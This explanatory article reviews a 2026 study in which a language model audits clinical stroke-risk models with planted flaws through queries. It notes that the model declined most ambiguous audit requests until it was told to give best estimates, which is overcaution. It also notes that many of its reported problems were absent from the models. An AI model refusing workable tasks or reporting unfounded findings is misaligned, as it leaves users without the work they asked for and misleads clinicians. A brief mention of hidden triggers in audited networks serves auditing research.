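A medical prediction model is easier to audit than a language model because it takes a short list of facts about a patient and returns a single number. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (November 2026), Zhiyu Liu and Xinyu Yang, of Tianjin Medical University and its general hospital, tested how well a language model can audit such models using only their predictions. They built 32 models from the records of real stroke patients and planted a flaw in 24 of them.

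Three years earlier, language models were poor at this kind of work. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) gave them more than 2,000 small functions that they could only query, such as one that returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America. The best system failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Descriptions tended to get the general behaviour right and miss local exceptions. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) reported better results with models designed to be readable. Language models could describe and debug these models and suggest hypotheses about the data, but Liu and Yang point out that nobody tested whether the surprising ones held in new patients.

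### Three kinds of planted flaw

The records come from the International Stroke Trial, which tested aspirin and heparin between 1991 and 1996. They cover 19,435 patients from 467 hospitals in 36 countries. Sandercock, Niewada and Członkowska (2011) made them public in *The International Stroke Trial database*.

Liu and Yang used 25 facts about each patient at the start of treatment, including age, blood pressure, level of consciousness and symptoms such as loss of speech. They trained the models on patients who joined the trial by March 1995 and tested them on the 7,686 who joined later. One set of models predicted death within six months, and the other predicted death or dependency on other people at six months.

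Each outcome had four kinds of model: a logistic regression, a neural network, gradient-boosted trees (which add up many small decision trees) and an explainable boosting machine (which adds up a separate curve for each input and for a few pairs of inputs). Given one patient who had the outcome and one who did not, each of the eight models gave the higher risk to the patient who had it about 79% of the time.

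The models express risk as log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the outcome. Among the later patients, 21.5% died, which is equivalent to log-odds of −1.30. Subtracting 1 from these log-odds lowers the predicted risk to 9.2%.

Liu and Yang made three flawed copies of each model by adding a function δ to its log-odds:

| Flaw | What δ does | Example | Patients affected |
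|---|---|---|---|
| Under-predicted subgroup | Subtracts 1 for patients who meet two or three conditions | The neural network underestimates the risk of death for women who have lost half their field of vision | 8% |
| Reversed risk factor | Turns the effect of a known risk factor into its opposite | In the gradient-boosted trees, drowsiness lowers the predicted risk of death | 22% |
| Implausible step | Adds or subtracts 1 above a cut-off | In the neural network, the predicted risk of death jumps when systolic blood pressure exceeds 159 | 54% |

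The formula for a reversal is

$$\delta(x)=-2\,\big(f(x)-f(x_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where *f* is the clean model and *x*<sub>ref</sub> is the same patient without the risk factor. If drowsiness raises a patient's log-odds by 0.77, δ subtracts 1.54, and drowsiness then lowers them by 0.77.

### The audit and the judge

GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times in separate sessions. It could write short programs that sent made-up patients to the model and returned the log-odds. It could not see the model's weights or any real patient's record. A typical audit took 16 minutes and used 12 programs, each of which could query the model on many made-up patients at once.

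The instructions named the kind of model, the outcome and the inputs. They called for a surrogate, a list of problems and a list of unexpected relationships, and allowed the list of problems to be empty. They did not mention planted flaws, but they defined a problem as an effect in the wrong direction, a group with the wrong risk or an abrupt step, which are the three kinds of flaw Liu and Yang had planted.

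Before the first audit, Liu and Yang noticed that the tool's error messages would have revealed the code that added the flaw, so they removed that information. They later checked all 1,219 programs from the 96 audits and found none that tried to look inside the tool instead of querying the model.

Every answer had to end with a block of data in a fixed format, so that a program could judge it by rules Liu and Yang had set before the audits. For a subgroup, the program measured overlap by dividing the number of patients in both the planted and reported groups by the number in at least one of them. If the planted group had 900 patients and the report covered 600 of them plus 200 others, the overlap would be 600 divided by 1,100, or about 55%. To pass, an answer needed an overlap of at least 50% and a reported error of at least half a unit in the right direction. For a reversal, GPT-6 Astra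 had to name the right input. For a step, it had to name the right input and direction, and its cut-off could be off by at most a tenth of the input's usual range.

The program also tested every other reported problem by querying the model. A reported subgroup or step passed if the model had it, in the stated direction, with an average size of at least 0.25. A report that a known risk factor had the opposite effect passed if the factor lowered predicted risk on average.

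### Accurate surrogates with 128 terms

Each surrogate was a formula with three kinds of term:

$$b_0+\sum_i b_i x_i+\sum_j c_j\max(x_j-k_j,\,0)+\sum_{i<l} d_{il}\,x_i x_l$$

The first sum treats each input as a straight line. The second lets the line bend at a chosen point *k*, for instance at age 70, and the third covers pairs of inputs that act together. The measure of fidelity was R², the share of the variation in the model's log-odds that the formula reproduces. For comparison, Liu and Yang fitted a standard statistical formula of the kind an analyst might use:

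| Kind of model | R²: GPT-6 Astra / analyst's formula | Average error in log-odds: GPT-6 Astra / analyst's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 / 0.988 | 0.010 / 0.077 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 / 0.973 | 0.085 / 0.155 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 / 0.948 | 0.141 / 0.209 |
| Neural network | 0.941 / 0.925 | 0.269 / 0.302 |
| All 32 models | 0.976 / 0.959 | 0.126 / 0.186 |

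These surrogates match the models' outputs closely, with a high R², but their errors are still large enough to matter for individual patients. An error of 0.269, the average for the neural networks, would change a risk of 21.5% to about 17% or 26%.

The surrogates are also long, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42 in the analyst's formula. A formula with more terms usually fits better, so the comparison would be fairer if Liu and Yang had also tried an automatic formula with 128 terms. They describe the surrogate as something one can test rather than something a doctor can read at a glance.

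### Nearly every flaw, and many other complaints

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three failures were on the same model, a logistic regression in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder (difficulty judging where things are). That effect, 0.29, was the smallest they reversed. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the 95% confidence interval for the success rate, 80% to 99%, treats the data as 24 models rather than 72 independent trials.

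A custom script by Liu and Yang found all 24 flaws. It searched groups defined by up to three conditions, checked a list of known risk factors for reversed effects, and looked for the largest step in each continuous input. Liu and Yang knew which kinds of flaw to look for and gave the script the list of risk factors, whereas GPT-6 Astra had to work out its own search and rely on its own medical knowledge.

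In 68 of the 69 successful audits, the planted flaw was the first problem on the list. But the lists also included other problems, and they were longer for clean models (17.3 problems on average) than for flawed ones (10.0). Of the 24 audits of clean models, 21 reported at least one problem. The top problem passed the program's check in only six of those 21, and in 11 the program found nothing like it in the model. A hospital that received such a list would not know whether its model had a serious flaw until someone tested the claims.

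The program could check 1,089 of the 1,132 reported problems, and 60% of them failed. Liu and Yang had expected 10%. After seeing the results, they sorted the failures into three groups:

| Result | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | 434 | 40% |
| Present in the model, but too small to pass | 412 | 38% |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

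Nearly all the problems that were too small were steps in the two kinds of model designed to predict in steps. Their median size was 0.15, enough to raise a risk from 21.5% to 24.1%, and one in eight was below 0.05. These reports were mostly accurate but rarely worth a doctor's time. The 164 reports in the last row are more serious because they described behavior the model did not show, at least not for any sizeable group of patients.

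Liu and Yang suggest that a program should check each claim against the model before a person reads it. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built a system like this for models that play a computer game. It splits a draft explanation into claims and tests the doubtful ones by changing the state of the game and querying the model again. They measured fidelity by having another language model use each explanation to predict what the game-playing model would do in new situations. The predictions were right 46% of the time with checked explanations and 20% of the time with the best existing method. When the explainer reflected on its draft without querying the model again, accuracy was 18%.

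### With and without the weights

GPT-6 Astra also audited two of the clean neural networks with access to their weights. The surrogates' mean R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. Two networks are too few to rule out a small benefit, but there was no sign of a large one.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, had already studied this comparison in more detail with simulated patients. They wrote a formula for the risk of death after a brain haemorrhage, used it to generate groups of 20,000 patients and trained neural networks on them. Because they had written the formula, they knew every true relationship. Most of the networks also received ten invented laboratory values, so GPT-6 Astra could not guess the planted relationships from medical knowledge. One of these relationships raised the log-odds of death when the third laboratory value exceeded 6:

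$$0.9\,\max(l_3-6,\,0)$$

For example, a patient with a value of 8 had log-odds 1.8 higher than a similar patient with a value of 6. Another relationship raised the risk only when two laboratory values were both high. A relationship counted as recovered if its effect in GPT-6 Astra's surrogate had the right direction and was at least half as large as in the network.

| What GPT-6 Astra could use | Weights in the network | Relationships recovered |
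|---|---|---|
| The weights, without any tools | 353 | 12 of 12 |
| The weights, without any tools | 1,217 | 5 of 6 |
| The weights, without any tools | 3,457 | 4 of 6 |
| The weights and a calculator | 353 to 38,401 | 27 of 27 |
| A calculator that returned only predictions | 3,457 and 38,401 | 12 of 12 |

With a calculator, GPT-6 Astra also never falsely reported a planted relationship in 21 audits of networks that had none. Without the calculator, it often could not do enough arithmetic on the larger networks and instead used a straight-line approximation around one typical patient. The ability to compute mattered, but seeing the weights added no measurable benefit.

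Liu and Yang also trained a network on records that understated the deaths of women farmers over 65, as can happen when patients go home to die. The network's log-odds for this group were 1.60 too low. GPT-6 Astra found the group in all three audits where it had the weights and a calculator, and in all three where it had only predictions. A script found the group in under a second but put the age limit at 70 instead of 65.

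Without tools and with only a brief general instruction, GPT-6 Astra had declined 17 of 21 requests to audit or repair a network, usually on the grounds that the request left something undefined. It declined none of 24 after Liu and Yang told it to choose the most defensible interpretation, always give its best estimate and leave out warnings. They used only this second instruction for the stroke models, and it may be one reason the lists of problems were so long.

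In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 work without a calculator. They gave it the weights of small networks that screen radiotherapy requests against four written rules, and it named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks. When given the results of up to 150 test cases instead of the weights, it found all five of the simpler flaws they tried, in two to three minutes rather than up to tens of minutes. It had more trouble with healthy networks, and with the weights it cleared two of five without being forced to give a verdict.

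Repairing a model requires access to its weights. Claude Opus 5.5 corrected all 16 of the flaws it had found, typically by changing three of a network's 433 parameters. In Liu and Yang's simulated study, GPT-6 Astra removed most of the bias against women farmers but also shifted other patients' log-odds by about 0.2 on average, and a short script did slightly better.

### Faithful to the model, wrong about patients

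The list of unexpected relationships was meant to show whether an audit can reveal something new about stroke. Across the eight clean models, GPT-6 Astra reported 601 relationships that were not already established, such as two symptoms together raising the risk more than their separate effects suggest. Liu and Yang tested each one in the patients who joined the trial later, adjusting for all 25 inputs. A relationship held if it had the stated direction and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

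They tested other sources in the same way, including a regression scan, which searches the training data directly without a prediction model or a language model.

| Source | Relationships | Held in later patients | Held, among those that also passed the same test on the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 601 | 11% | 33% |
| Regression scan | 101 | 28% | 30% |
| Strongest interactions in the models | 348 | 10% | 23% |
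| Random pairs of inputs | 348 | 6% | 12% |
| Established risk factors | 17 | 100% | 100% |

A relationship with no real effect would pass this test about 2.5% of the time by chance, and a real but weak one could fail because there were too few patients, so 11% is not the exact share of true relationships. It is still low for a list that a reader might take as medical findings. The regression scan's 28% looks better partly because its list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates. Among relationships that had already passed the test on the training data, the two lists did about equally well. The scan had also found 16 of the 19 distinct relationships from GPT-6 Astra that passed both tests.

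A faithful description can contain so much noise because a flexible model learns chance patterns in its training data along with the real ones. Suppose 200 patients in the training data have a certain pair of symptoms and their true risk of death is 20%. About 40 should die, but by chance 52 do. A model that learns this gives the group a risk of 26%, which raises its log-odds by 0.34. An auditor who reports the increase describes the model correctly, but the increase will not appear in later patients. A deviation this large, in either direction, happens by chance about once in 25 times. With 25 inputs there are 300 pairs, so if every pair defined such a group, about a dozen would deviate this much.

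Only 103 of the 601 relationships passed the test even on the training data. Many of the others were probably too weak to detect in that data, or were artefacts of how a model fits curves and steps. Such artefacts appeared in the simulated study, where Liu and Yang trained three networks on different random samples of the same patients. All three learned an interaction between two laboratory values that was not in the formula used to generate the data. Agreement between models trained on the same patients is therefore weak evidence that a relationship is real.

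*Evolving Explanations* (2026) separates the two kinds of accuracy even more sharply. It used language models to explain formulas that a program had fitted to data. Some of the formulas fit very poorly, with an R² as low as 0.12, yet 90% of the attempts to explain them succeeded, because success meant describing the formula, not the data.

Better models would not completely remove the gap. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfect explanation of a perfectly accurate model doesn't establish how a disease works, because the model may reach its predictions differently from how the disease produces its outcomes. Showing that the two match takes outside evidence, such as an experiment. Chen, Janizek and colleagues had made a similar distinction for Shapley values between being true to the model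 and being true to the data.

Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026) also found this problem in the same trial. In *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*, they used 17 methods to predict which patients would benefit most from aspirin, and none was reliable. One method scored 0.972 on its training patients but 0.491 on test patients from the same trial, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Aspirin's effect may vary little between patients, in which case there was little to find except noise.

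Even the relationships that held may not apply to patients today. The later patients were in the same trial and had joined by May 1996. Sandercock and colleagues note that no patients in the trial received clot-dissolving drugs, and that specialised stroke units were not yet widely available.

### Announced flaws and 25 inputs

The 96% success rate applies to large flaws of three kinds that the instructions named. Liu and Yang acknowledge that their test therefore does not show what a language model would find without that hint. This limitation matters most for the comparison with the script, since a general auditor is most useful when nobody knows what to look for. Most of the flaws changed the log-odds by a full unit, and GPT-6 Astra missed the smallest reversal in all three attempts.

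The models were also small enough to search thoroughly. Of the 25 inputs, 21 are yes-or-no facts, which form 210 pairs and 1,330 groups of three. A program can query all of these in moments, but not all the equivalent combinations of pixels in a scan. Rare flaws are harder to find even in small models. In Nusrat and Nusrat's study, some networks had a hidden trigger that made them wrongly approve certain requests when a volume fell within a narrow range. Claude Opus 5.5 found the trigger in one of three networks by examining the weights and in another of the three through queries.

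GPT-6 Astra may also have benefited from knowing some results of the International Stroke Trial, which is public and much analysed. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, shows how such knowledge can mislead. Claude Opus 5.5 read the weights of an image classifier whose ten outputs Ahmed had rearranged. It grouped the outputs correctly but gave them class names that fitted the usual order of a well-known collection. Kim and colleagues warn that on familiar tables of data, a language model may predict another model's outputs from general knowledge of the task, which makes its explanations look more faithful than they are. In the stroke test, this concern applies more to the unexpected relationships than to the planted flaws, because the flaws were new.

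The task was also to describe the models' outputs, not their internal steps. The instructions required GPT-6 Astra to write its surrogates from straight lines, bends and products. An R² of 0.941 for the neural networks doesn't mean that they contain anything similar, since different computations can give the same outputs. The tool planted each flaw by adding δ after a model had computed its answer, so searching the neural network's weights would not have revealed the jump at a blood pressure of 159.
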